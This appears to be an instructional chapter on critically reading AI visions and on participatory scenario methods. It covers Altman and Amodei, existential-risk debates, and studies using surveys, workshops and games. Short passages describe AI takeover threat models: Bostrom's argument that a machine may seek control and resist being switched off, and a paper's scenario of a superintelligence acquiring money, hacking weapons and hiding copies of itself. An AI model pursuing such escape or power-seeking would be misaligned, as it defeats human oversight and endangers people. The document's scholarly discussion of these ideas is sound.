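In September 2024 Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, published the essay *The Intelligence Age* on his website. He writes that "everyone's life can be better than anyone's life is now". The essay is about a thousand words long, which makes it convenient to practise on.

1. Choose the texts, and write down the rule for choosing them before reading closely. One essay is enough for a claim about that essay. A claim about what OpenAI tells the public would also need its charter, its testimony to lawmakers and its advertising. A claim about AI companies in general would need several companies, including some that seem unlikely to fit.
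2. Find the unstated assumptions. A good place to look is a sentence in which something happens but nobody does it. Altman sums up a whole research programme in the words "deep learning worked", which Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, singles out for making a series of choices sound like a fact of nature. With people put back in, the sentence might say that some researchers bet on neural networks when others preferred rival methods, and that investors later paid for enormous computers. A reader of that version can ask what else they might have paid for.
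3. Ask who acts and who benefits. It helps to replace every "we" with a name. When Altman writes that "we" worked out how to melt sand and turn it into computer chips, he means humanity over thousands of years. The "we" who have to navigate the risks are presumably a few companies and governments. The reader can then list who gains, who pays, and which of them had a say.
4. Look for the futures left out. Change the owner of the technology, or the speed at which it arrives, and search the text for a reason to reject that version. Could a public laboratory build the same system? Could it take fifty years? If the author gives no reason, that future is missing from the text but the author hasn't refuted it.

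Readers can easily overdo the search for missing futures, because every author leaves out nearly everything. It doesn't matter that Altman doesn't discuss fishing. He also doesn't mention what OpenAI owes its investors, and that omission matters more because he promises a better life for everyone while the investors expect a return.

### Claims of inevitability

Barkett compares Altman's essay with *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the following month. Amodei's essay is about ten times as long and much more hedged. Barkett reads both closely for their wording and omissions and finds the same four moves in each.

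Both men distance themselves from grand claims before making them. Amodei says he is put off by AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, then imagines AI curing most mental illness and doubling the human lifespan. Altman's disclaimer is only two sentences long. Both also present AI as the next stage of a history that was already heading there. Altman's version runs from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age. They admit there are risks but don't change their forecasts. Each makes his own company seem indispensable while hardly mentioning it. Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice in his essay, and neither author discusses competitors or revenue.

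OpenAI and Anthropic are rivals, and their leaders have good reasons to sound different. Because they make similar moves anyway, Barkett concludes that the moves come at least partly from the position the two companies share. Both are building something that could change everything, few laws govern it, and many people doubt their motives, so each company needs to look like the natural guardian of the future.

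Barkett's most useful contribution is a test for caveats. An ordinary caveat narrows the claims that follow, so an author who deleted it would have to change something else. Amodei could delete his remarks about prophets without changing the rest of his essay. But he also lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of experiments and the shortage of data, and these are presumably why his main guess is that biology will advance ten times faster, not a hundred. Barkett accepts that the list is real analysis but says its function is to make the optimism look calculated, though it could easily serve both purposes.

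The evidence for inevitability is weaker. One of Barkett's main quotations is Amodei's claim that humanity was already heading towards democracy, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", which stops short of calling the outcome inevitable. Barkett's method also makes it hard to find evidence against the interpretation. If Amodei had mentioned Anthropic on every page, a critic would have called the essay an advertisement. He mentions it twice, and Barkett treats the restraint as part of the strategy. To test the interpretation, a reader would need to decide in advance what a chief executive could write that would not fit it.

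Barkett uses no comparison case, arguing that no other company is in quite the same position, and calls the absence informative. But it is just a gap, and the obvious way to fill it would be to look for the same moves in texts by people who don't run an AI company.

In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) used the same four sets of questions to analyze one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, warns in *The Problem* that superintelligent AI would probably wipe out humanity. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues for speeding technology up in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) studies the harm that AI does to marginalized people, and its text is a statement of its research philosophy.

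| Question | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the future like? | Superintelligence pursues its own goals and humanity dies | Growth without limit, perhaps beyond Earth | Technology serves marginalized communities, who may also refuse it |
| Who wins and who loses? | Whoever controls AI gains briefly, then everyone loses | Builders lead, markets spread the gains, and regulators get in the way | Elites win at present, and communities should share the power and the pay |
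| What are science and technology? | A process that can slip out of human hands | The answer to every material problem | A political activity that should follow a community's needs |
| Who can change the course of events? | Governments acting together to build an "off switch" | Entrepreneurs, if left alone | Communities and the researchers who work with them |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic. If they are right, this counts against Barkett's argument. Neither MIRI nor DAIR sells a leading AI model, so running a company that sells one can't be what makes people write as though the future were settled.

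But they use the word "determinist" very loosely. MIRI predicts disaster unless governments stop the technology, and DAIR expects AI to deepen inequality unless people organize against it. A warning isn't determinist just because it predicts harm if nobody acts. DAIR's position is almost the opposite of technological determinism, since it explains what technology does by who holds power. Andreessen fits the description best.

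Oldenburg and Papyshev also chose only one text per camp, from prominent organizations, and they call the result a snapshot. One text can't show how much the members of a camp disagree, or whether most of them would sign it. The texts differ in kind, too. Barkett at least compared two essays for the general public, whereas DAIR's text is mostly about how to conduct research and pay the people who take part. Oldenburg and Papyshev write that DAIR criticizes both MIRI's panic and Andreessen's triumphalism, but DAIR's statement dates from 2022, before either of the other texts. Their claim must therefore rest on what they know about DAIR in general, which is reasonable to bring in but isn't a finding about the document.

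### Promises that nobody can check yet

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, uses the term "deep hype" for long-lasting overpromising about a transformed civilization, set so far into an undefined future that it is almost impossible to check now. Nobody can yet tell, for example, whether general AI will take humanity to the stars. Ordinary hype, such as the advertising for a new phone, is soon tested by customers and tends to end in disappointment after a while. Deep hype can keep attracting money and attention because its promises are never tested.

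The vagueness of the term "general AI" helps companies keep making promises about it. It can cover almost any use, so when one promise disappoints, another can take its place. A company that promises a better insulin, by contrast, will struggle to recover if patients don't improve.

Belsunces Gonçalves collected public statements and documents from people who promote or warn about AGI, and sorted the uncertainties in them into nine kinds. Four concern the technology itself: what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it will make money. The others concern its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. The clearest examples involve money and dates. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI by profits of at least $100 billion rather than by what the system can do. In 2011 Shane Legg, a founder of DeepMind,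 gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. In 2025 DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said that AGI could lead to an era of colonizing the galaxy, which he thought would begin in 2030.

Sociotechnical fictions are scenarios, prototypes, metaphors and technical documents that let people act as if a technology already existed. Because they come from engineers and companies, hardly anyone recognizes them as fiction. Belsunces Gonçalves describes a loop in which uncertainty leaves room for fictions, fictions attract investment, and investment makes the fictions seem more credible. Venture capital suits this loop because its investors look for companies that have no profits yet but might grow enormously. The Stargate project, a plan for $500 billion of AI infrastructure, takes its name from a science fiction franchise.

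The idea of "deep hype" is useful for sorting the promises within a text. A reader can check whether each promise has a date and whether anyone has said what would count as failure. Hassabis gave a date for the start of his era, but a reader in 2030 would struggle to say whether it had begun. Legg's forecast also has a date but depends on a disputed definition. *AI 2027* contains many dated claims, which other people have since scored, but nobody can check its ending yet. "Deep hype" is therefore a better label for particular claims than for authors.

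Belsunces Gonçalves gives no rule for choosing the statements, so they show that people say such things but not how common such statements are. Belsunces Gonçalves also attributes the promotion of AGI to "cyberlibertarians" who reject democratic regulation, and says that warnings of extinction reinforce calls for unregulated progress. This argument is shaky because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who gives such warnings, wrote in *Time* that AI development should be shut down, a position that opponents of regulation would be unlikely to share. Belsunces Gonçalves also misdates the open letter that called for a pause in AI training, which came out in March 2023, by placing it six days after Altman's testimony to the US Senate that May.

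Parts of this argument are now out of date. Belsunces Gonçalves calls AGI a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible", and says that deep hype often drives investment without delivering tangible progress. But AI systems now do research and prove famous conjectures, which is hard to describe as anything other than tangible progress, even if people can still disagree about whether any system counts as AGI. The concept of deep hype works just as well if it depends only on whether anyone can check the promise, so it shouldn't depend on the technology being impossible.

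The claim that AGI lacks a clear path to profit needs updating, because revenue is no longer speculative, although lasting profits still are. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had third-quarter revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the previous quarter.

### What 81 papers leave out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) worked with far more material. In September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of academic publications, for papers that mentioned AI together with phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates, and read the abstracts of the rest. They then read 110 papers in full and excluded 29 that didn't meet their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They wanted to know how its author defined AI and risk and judged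 timing and probability, and what the author said about the money, materials and institutions that AI depends on.

Bareis and colleagues found that many authors define AI by its rivalry with humans and measure its progress with games and tests. Many link the loss of control to consciousness or free will, without explaining how a machine would acquire either. Authors often give exact figures even for events that have never happened. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another gives a 5% chance of AGI within the next few years. Bareis and colleagues think that such numbers make an author look like an expert on the future and make readers feel they have to act.

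The omissions are more striking. Almost no paper discusses where the chips and electricity come from, who invests, or what governments do. In most of them, AI gets cleverer as if on its own. Among the few exceptions, the philosopher David Thorstad wrote about physical limits on computing, and Leggett compared uncontrollable AI with the market economy, much as Chiang does.

Bareis and colleagues turn these points into a checklist that readers can add to the procedure above. Does the author start with AI and switch to AGI halfway through? What would prove that people had lost control? Who owns the machines? Does the author, or the author's employer, gain from the attention? These questions are useful for reading both company essays and philosophy papers, and the first is especially useful for noticing when an argument changes its subject.

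The evidence is still thinner than one might expect from 81 papers. Bareis and colleagues write "many", "a considerable proportion" and "almost no contribution" where they could have given counts, though they published the list of papers, so someone else could count. Their search would also miss a paper about AI alignment that used none of their phrases, and they left out books, blogs and technical reports, although they acknowledge that much of this debate happens there. *AI 2027*, which came out after the search, covers computing power, spying and governments at length.

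They also mistake the position of Andreessen, one of the main figures, when they write that his ties to the US vice president helped bring the existential risk agenda into American policymaking. Oldenburg and Papyshev are clearly right to treat him as an opponent of that agenda. In the manifesto, he writes that deaths are a form of murder if AI could have prevented them but people held it back.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that the catastrophes in these papers are "wishful worries" (problems that would be nicer to have than our real ones) rather than plausible futures. This goes too far, because they have shown only that many authors argue badly for the danger, and a badly argued claim can still be true. A claim that nobody has supported well may deserve less attention from a minister, but only because the minister lacks evidence, which a better paper could supply.

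Some of their technical points are also dated. They object that authors infer general ability from tests and closed games, which was a fair complaint about chess. But proving a theorem that nobody had proved before is much better evidence of ability than a high score, because there is no answer key, though it is still a leap from mathematics to running a country. They also cite Thorstad's argument that the facts didn't support accelerating growth, because hardware was improving more slowly and each discovery took more research. METR's later estimate for Anthropic points to acceleration. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that improvements in algorithms had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Slower hardware improvement therefore limits growth less than it seemed to, though Thorstad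 may still be right that physics will eventually impose a limit.

Kaplan's article supports Oldenburg and Papyshev's objection that President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, treated a model's size as a measure of its danger. The order set a threshold for closer attention at 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it, including some that advanced the frontier.

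### Whose interest it serves, and whether it is true

Grba is much harsher than any of these authors, and concludes that speculative AI is "utterly frivolous but not harmless". Grba mainly criticizes existential risk studies and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find how to do the most good.

Some of this applies the four-step procedure well. Grba finds that Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a book about keeping AI aligned with human interests, rests on the unstated assumption that those interests don't conflict. Grba also asks who benefits when leading AI companies warn about AGI and suggest that only firms with strong internal controls should be licensed to build it, and the answer is those same companies. Grba examines proposed remedies as well as fears. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once discussed protecting civilization from dangerous inventions by making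 everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. This idea would appeal to a dictator, whatever one thinks of the danger it addresses.

Much of the rest is about people's characters and associations. Grba brings up a racist email that Bostrom sent in 1996, and the 25-year prison sentence of Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who ran a fraudulent cryptocurrency exchange. Grba also calls programmers' maturity and sense of social responsibility "chronically iffy", citing among other things an article on why autistic children are good at coding. Facts about a movement's donors and leaders have no bearing on whether people could lose control of a machine, though they can matter to someone deciding whether to join or fund the movement.

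This approach also leads Grba to miss Bostrom's argument. Bostrom argues that almost any goal is easier for a machine to reach if it has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so it may seek control as a means to something else. Grba objects that there is no reason to expect software with a fixed goal to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom doesn't assume that it will.

Grba mocks a speaker who said that an AI that helped us understand mathematics would let us solve the world's economy. AI now proves major theorems and the economy has hardly changed, so Grba was right to distrust that inference. But Grba also relies on the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's 2019 judgment that speculation about superintelligence would remain science fiction until we understood intelligence better. That judgment has held up less well, because engineers have since built systems that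 do much of what seemed speculative then, without first having to agree on what intelligence is.

Showing that a belief serves someone's interest doesn't show that it is false, as Alexander's joke about Watson and Crick makes clear. An author's motive matters most when we have to take their word for something, such as the abilities of an unreleased model. If we can check the claim ourselves, we can ignore the motive. In Todd's comparison of AI forecasts, the company leaders had the most to gain from optimism, yet their forecasts were closer than those of the superforecasters, who presumably had much less at stake. Discounting each forecast according to the forecaster's motives would have produced worse predictions. Todd was scoring claims about progress in AI, however, so the result doesn't justify trusting a company's promises about who will benefit. Barkett avoids treating motive as proof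 of error. He argues that Altman's and Amodei's visions can't replace a wider debate, and says outright that the point isn't whether they are wrong. His argument would hold even if every prediction came true.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply to critics who think the existential risk from AI is overblown. They notice that these critics mostly wrote for newspapers and blogs, so they restate three popular arguments as premises and conclusions and test each step.

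The most familiar argument is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Swoboda and colleagues break it down into four supposed effects of such talk, and ask whether each one happens, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. One supposed effect is more investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the worry. Another is that politicians neglect present problems, but in 2024 California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks. Bareis and colleagues use the same bill as evidence that fear of extinction is shaping policy. The bill partly supports both views, since it reached the governor but he vetoed it.

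Swoboda and colleagues show that the critics haven't proved that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but they don't rule it out. Their main evidence is a 2023 blog post by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in present harms had held steady or grown. His figures can't establish whether interest would have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. The reply by Swoboda and colleagues is a problem for Belsunces Gonçalves and for Bareis and colleagues, who assume that attention given to one problem comes at the expense of another, but it doesn't affect Barkett's argument.

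Another argument is that the real danger is human weakness, such as carelessness or greed, so there is little need to study superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if "weakness" covers only ordinary failings, it may not account for every route to disaster, because many researchers could each act sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. If it covers any mistake anyone might make, the claim is trivially true. People may also need to study extreme scenarios to learn which weaknesses matter most.

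The last argument is that humanity will have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one", and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, thought that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried. Swoboda and colleagues reply that people may not recognize a dangerous system before they finish building it, and that competition discourages anyone from stopping. No AI lab took the six-month pause requested in the 2023 letter.

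Their case is weaker for the period after someone has built a superintelligence, which they define as far better than humans at almost everything. They reason that it could get money from financial markets, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself around the world. But every copy would need suitable chips and a lot of electricity, which somebody owns and pays for. The question about infrastructure that Bareis and colleagues ask of the 81 papers is just as useful here, and so is their question about who gains. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter asking for the pause. That is a reason to check the paper's account of how the labs responded, which is easy to do because the labs went on releasing more powerful models.

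## Bringing other people into the imagining

One writer invented the claimants, the officials and the council in the benefits-office scenario, and also decided what would upset each of them. Better arithmetic wouldn't fix this weakness. Someone who has never lived on benefits might not think of a woman whose teenage son translates her calls to the office. A general AI agent would speak her language, so she could discuss her debts without him listening. The scenario missed this advantage, and presumably some harms as well.

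A researcher who wants help has to decide who writes the stories, who judges them and how much control the participants get. These decisions are largely independent. The researcher can write a story and ask claimants to criticize it, or can ask claimants to write the stories but still decide alone which of their worries to report.

### Fifty-nine computing papers

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues looked at how computer scientists have made these choices in *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025). They searched the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's main professional society, for full papers from January 2015 to January 2025 with phrases such as "scenario writing" or "speculative design" in the title or abstract. They found 555 records, discarded 436 after reading the abstracts and another 60 after reading the papers, and kept 59. Forty of those were published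 between 2022 and 2024, and 21 were mainly about AI.

| Main purpose | Papers | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what people need and value | 22 | How older people want a voice assistant to give health information |
| Helping marginalized groups imagine their own technology | 12 | Futures that young Black adults designed |
| Prompting ethical reflection | 10 | Devices for communicating with pets |
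| Anticipating threats | 10 | Augmented reality that deceives its users |
| Exploring reactions to something new | 5 | A stick for sharing smells |

The review also sorts the papers by how much control participants had, using four levels from earlier work by Delgado and colleagues. The third column of the table below applies each level to the benefits office.

| Level | What participants can do | In the benefits office | Papers |
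|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | React to what the researchers offer | Claimants say which of the two branches they prefer | 21 |
| Include | Change what the researchers offer | Claimants add a right to speak to a person | 13 |
| Collaborate | Help to create the scenario, with less power than the researchers | Claimants help to write the branches, and the researchers choose the final version | 17 |
| Own | Run the process and decide what comes of it | A claimants' association chooses what to imagine and what to do with the result | 5 |

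In the other three papers, the authors wrote and judged the scenarios by themselves.

Barnett and colleagues emphasize that non-experts had a crucial role in 64% of the papers, but this figure includes papers in which they only evaluated scenarios that experts had written. At the "consult" level, experts alone wrote the scenarios in 19 of the 21 papers. Non-experts also tended to have the least control when the purpose was to learn what people need, which was the most common purpose. A reader therefore can't tell the level of participation from the word "participatory" alone.

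The review contains little about general AI, partly because Barnett and colleagues excluded entirely fictional technologies, such as ones that manipulate time or dreams. That rule removed only two papers at the abstract stage, but their requirement that a technology be "emerging" removed 100 more. Under these rules, a reviewer could reasonably keep a story about a machine that can do any intellectual work as AI or exclude it as fantasy. The counts mostly describe how people imagine things like voice assistants and deepfake detectors, which they can compare with something they already use. The search terms also left out "design fiction" and role-play, so the review could easily have missed relevant work.

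### Asking a hundred strangers

An online survey is a cheap way to collect stories from many people. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, asked people in the European Union for stories of about 300 words, set five years in the future, in which AI that generates text, images or video damages the news. The researchers recruited 52 news consumers, 52 people who had worked in journalism, marketing or creative writing, and 52 people in information technology. They paid each person £11, plus £2 if their story was in the best tenth. After removing 20 stories that were off the subject and 17 that a machine had probably written, they had 119.

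The three groups focused on different things. News consumers wrote about mental harm and no longer knowing what to believe. Professional writers wrote the most about the quality of journalism, while technologists raised hacking and proposed most of the technical fixes. All three groups wrote about lost jobs and fake news. Kieslich and colleagues point out that the press already covered both subjects heavily, so the number of stories participants wrote about a harm partly reflects how much news coverage it gets.

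The researchers also asked whether a legal duty to label AI-made content would have changed the story. Eleven of the professional writers (29%) thought it wouldn't work at all, compared with seven of the technologists (18%) and five of the news consumers (15%). With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance. Still, it makes sense that people who produce content for a living would have the least faith in a label, and an official who consulted only news consumers would miss their view.

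None of the 119 writers mentioned the environmental harms of AI, which experts routinely list. This may be because the instructions directed their attention to the news. The writers were also much alike, with 106 describing themselves as white and 84 holding a degree. Recruiting more people doesn't broaden a scenario much if they all follow the same news.

In *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), the same team then asked Americans about personal chatbots, this time allowing stories with good outcomes. Of the 106 stories, 47 described something good for individuals and 40 something bad. Only five described something good for society, while 26 described something bad. This pattern could be accurate, because a technology can help each user and still harm everyone collectively, as cars do in a traffic jam. It could also be misleading, because people know their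 own lives at first hand but learn about society largely from the news, which reports more harm than good.

Kieslich and colleagues also looked for differences between groups of writers. Harms appeared in 59% of the stories by white participants and 44% of those by everyone else, the only statistically significant difference they found. They rightly call this part exploratory. They tested nine characteristics against two outcomes, and at the usual threshold, 18 tests will produce about one such result by chance even if no real differences exist.

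Neither survey was about general AI. Before writing about chatbots, participants read an account of what such programs could and couldn't do, and saw a screenshot of ChatGPT. A survey about general AI would have to describe a machine that nobody has used, and many participants would probably fill in the rest from films. In the chatbot study, researchers suspected 16 people of using a language model, and 14 of them withdrew when challenged. Researchers would struggle to tell who had written the stories in a new survey, because today's models are much better at imitating how an ordinary person writes in a hurry.

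Some researchers have a model write the stories on purpose. Barnett and two colleagues did this in *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024), which tests how people perceive the effects of a regulation. They prompt the model for a story set in the United States in 2029 and tell it not to propose solutions or let the characters reflect on what the story implies, so readers have to work that out for themselves. A model can also rewrite the story with one law changed, which a human volunteer would find tedious. But it draws on what people have already written, so it is unlikely to include the boy who translates his mother's calls if nobody has written about him.

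### Workshops

In Shamika Klassen and Casey Fiesler's Black Mirror Writers Room, computer science students take a technology and invent an episode of *Black Mirror*, the dystopian television series, about what it might do to people. The exercise needs no training in ethics, and it gets future engineers to look for harm before they build anything. But because something has to go wrong in every episode, the episodes can't show how likely that harm is. Students usually start from technology that exists or soon could, but a class could also choose general AI.

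A workshop can also bring together people whose interests conflict. For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) held six two-hour sessions with 13 managers and 10 workers about "manager clones", AI agents that imitate how a particular manager talks and decides. Each participant first described real occasions when a manager's presence or absence had mattered, and imagined a clone in the manager's place. They then spent 15 minutes writing a story about one of these situations or something new. The others responded in character as managers or workers in that story.

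A company vice president thought a clone could take over introducing new employees, a task they found "repetitive and a waste of time". A worker with less than two years' experience said this was exactly when she would want a real person. A scholar writing alone could miss her objection, since most scholars have introduced many newcomers and would probably have agreed with the vice president.

The stories also gave power to low-ranking employees. In one, a worker learns what "Georgebot" is trying to achieve, manipulates it into giving his team a bigger budget, embezzles the money and takes his impressive experience to another company with AI bosses. In another, a manager walks through the office and nobody looks up, because the clone has already told them everything they need to know. Several participants wondered who would take the blame for a clone's mistakes, which is the gap in responsibility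 that List described with the ferry company.

Hu and colleagues knew that managers might dominate the sessions, so they rotated the speaking order and encouraged workers to challenge managers' proposals. Participants still found it hard to imagine a workplace without the usual hierarchy, and the researchers suggest holding sessions for workers only. Most participants came from design, media and technology teams, and none worked in a warehouse or a call centre, where software already directs much of the work.

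The clones extend products that companies already sell, so this study too concerns a system nearer than general AI. Its design would transfer easily to the benefits office. Claimants and former caseworkers could agree on one specification of the agent, so that they were all discussing the same system, and then write separately before they met.

### Do stories help people notice more?

None of these projects had a comparison group, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*. They asked 45 people, mostly from computing and data analysis, to fill in a form about an AI health product, listing at least two good uses and two bad ones. A third only filled in the form. Another third first read two short stories that a language model had written about the product, one hopeful and one bleak. The rest read stories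 and also had a discussion with AI agents playing experts, such as a doctor and a research scientist.

| | Form only | Stories | Stories and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Harms named | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Different kinds of harm | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share of answers in the three commonest kinds | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Length of session in minutes | 30–45 | 40–50 | 45–55 |

The groups named about the same number of harms, but those with stories spread them over more kinds. Zhao and colleagues measure the spread with Shannon entropy, the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all the kinds, where *p* is the share of answers of each kind. Entropy is zero if every answer is of the same kind and rises as the answers become more varied. It was 2.33 for the form alone, 2.93 with stories and 3.70 with stories and discussion. Raising 2 to each of these powers shows that the answers were as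 varied as if they had been spread evenly over about 5, 8 and 13 kinds of harm.

Privacy and well-being made up 55% of the answers from people without stories. The figure in the abstract is 79.1% because it also includes the loss of a service or benefit.

The wider range is probably real, but its cause is less clear. People who read stories also had longer sessions, and their introduction included five extra slides on using stories to think about harm. The AI experts asked leading questions about what could go wrong, so participants may have repeated worries they had just heard. Seven kinds of harm came up only after a discussion, and these accounted for just 15 answers in total. Two people sorted the answers into kinds of harm and agreed only moderately, so sorting a few answers differently could have removed some of the rarer kinds.

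Zhao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model playing 150 participants from short biographies. The range of harms again grew with stories and grew further with discussion. The researchers take this as supporting evidence, but the simulated participants had no experience of illness or hospitals. If they respond to the material as people do, much of the variety may come from the material itself.

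An experiment can also measure what people do instead of what they list. In *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025), Iyad Rahwan, Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon propose putting present-day people into controlled simulations of a possible future and recording their attitudes and behaviour. They cite the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl's remark that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not just the automobile, and they want to study such consequences of technology in a laboratory.

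The three had already done something similar with driverless cars. In surveys they published in 2016, most people approved of a car that would sacrifice its passenger to save several pedestrians, but would rather ride in one that protected them. A novelist could have imagined this conflict between what people want for everyone and what they want for themselves, but the surveys showed that it was common.

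Their proposal covers any future technology, so it could include general AI. Researchers could have a hidden person play the machine or, for many office tasks, use a current AI agent. They could give half the participants a refusal from the agent and the other half the same refusal signed by an official, then compare how many in each group appeal. Researchers can't easily simulate the passage of years, though. In the benefits-office scenario, the signatures worked until the fourth year, when the finance department cut the officials' reading time. Participants would also judge the technology by today's morals, just as people asked about the contraceptive pill in 1955 would have judged it by the morals of their time.

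### A game about general AI

Intelligence Rising is a role-play game whose designers include Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher and James Fox. Players lead governments and AI companies as AI becomes capable of transforming society. They decide what to research, what to regulate and whom to trust, and facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Gruetzemacher, Avin and two colleagues, draws on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. Races between the players were destabilizing. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to sustain them, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

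A game has an advantage over a story by one author, who always knows what the other side is planning. The economist Thomas Schelling, who helped run war games for American officials, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Other players can think of some of those things.

The game's designers decide how quickly research produces results and how dangerous a reckless project is, so if races keep ending badly, this is partly because of the rules. The evidence also comes from observations by the facilitators, who had an obvious interest in the game. To separate the players' contribution from the designers', someone could run the game with several sets of rules and see which patterns persist.

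| Project | Who does the imagining | Who judges the result | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kieslich and colleagues on news | 119 people in the EU | The researchers sort the harms | Generative AI in the news |
| Kieslich and colleagues on chatbots | 106 people in the US | The researchers sort the effects | Personal chatbots |
| Black Mirror Writers Room | Students | The class discusses the episodes | Usually existing or near-future technology |
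| Hu and colleagues | 13 managers and 10 workers | Participants debate, then the researchers sort the themes | AI stand-ins for managers |
| Zhao and colleagues | A language model writes stories, then people list harms | The researchers sort the harms | Healthcare AI |
| *The Science Fiction Science Method* | The researchers build the simulation | The researchers measure what participants do | Any future technology |
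| Intelligence Rising | Designers and players | The facilitators | General AI |

Only one project in the table is mainly about general AI. Its players take the roles of people in charge, such as a president or a chief executive, and none of them plays a benefits claimant.

### Whose worries?

Critics of speculative design have long complained that it reflects the worries of comfortable designers. In 2014 Luiza Prado and Pedro Oliveira, two Brazilian design researchers, criticized a project that imagined a government rationing food and giving manual workers a diet of mostly starch. The project presented this as a disturbing future, although millions of people already lived with scarcity every day and the new element was that it would happen in a rich country.

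Christina Harrington and Tawanna Dillahunt similarly argue, in a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, that stories of future technology hardly ever include marginalized people and centre on "the needs of white affluent citizens" from rich countries. This criticism is especially strong for stories about general AI. Many people on benefits have dealt for years with a system they can't argue with, while a lawyer may find it horrifying that such a system might one day decide her future.

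The objection shows that a list of worries is incomplete, but the worries on it may still be right. A danger that only rich designers have noticed could still harm the poor most. The objection also applies to academic critics, who are seldom poor themselves. They may focus their scenarios on the loss of judgment and creativity because academics would hate to lose them.

The replies come from people who accept the complaint but want to keep the method. One reply draws on feminist theory. Haraway argued in 1988 that every account of the world comes from a particular position, including accounts that claim to come from nowhere. On this view, designers can't avoid having a position, but they can say what it is and work with people who have others. Klassen and colleagues worked this way in 2024 with Black women, femmes and non-binary people. The participants brainstormed aloud together, and the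 researchers turned their ideas into scenarios and digital objects. The review counts this as collaboration, not ownership, and the researchers could still have changed the ideas without meaning to.

Afrofuturism is a tradition of art and thought that reassesses the history of the African diaspora and imagines its future through science fiction, technology and music. It therefore starts from people most design fiction leaves out. Kirsten Bray and Harrington used it to help young people, especially Black and Latino youth, imagine fairer futures. Harrington and Dillahunt gave a group of young Black adults enough control over their project that Barnett and colleagues placed it at the "own" level.

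Working-class residents of Detroit had similar control in a project by Lu, Wikstrom and Dillahunt. The researchers hoped that communities could form their own sociotechnical imaginaries instead of living with those that institutions and markets produce. This is difficult because an imaginary in Jasanoff and Kim's sense has institutional backing, which a neighbourhood's plan lacks until somebody funds it.

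Researchers working with Indigenous communities have changed the format as well as the participants. Muashekele and colleagues went on "future walks" with ovaHimba people in Namibia and Angola, talking about the energy technology they would like as they passed through their own communities. In a remote part of Morocco, Rüller and colleagues used storyboards without text so that Imazighen people who couldn't read could take part. Both teams had worked with the communities for years. A 300-word writing task in English would have excluded many of these participants before anyone asked them a question. (The Indigenous Protocol and AI group extends such thinking to AI itself.)

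Hsueh and colleagues say that disabled people "have long been doing critical design", because they have always had to criticize and remake buildings and tools that other people designed badly. Researchers who ask disabled people to speculate are therefore joining work that was already under way.

These replies answer the claim that speculative design can *only* express privileged worries, but they don't show that most speculative design does better, since just five of the 59 papers reached the "own" level. They also give little evidence of what the same communities would think of general AI, because most of the projects were about subjects such as energy, literacy and health care. A researcher who wants to find out shouldn't assume participants will want to talk about bias and surveillance, since they may be more interested in getting free legal advice late at night.

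### A longer list and a more accurate one

Participation can clearly make a list of harms longer or more varied, but none of these studies shows whether it makes the list more accurate. Zhao and colleagues say that they measured breadth and that they don't claim every harm is equally plausible.

Suppose that ten serious harms occur at the benefits office. A planner working alone had listed six harms, of which five happened. A workshop had listed 17, of which eight happened. The workshop missed two harms while the planner missed five, but the workshop raised nine false alarms and the planner raised one. The council should prefer the workshop's list if it can check each warning with a phone call, but the planner's list may be more useful if each warning requires a new department.

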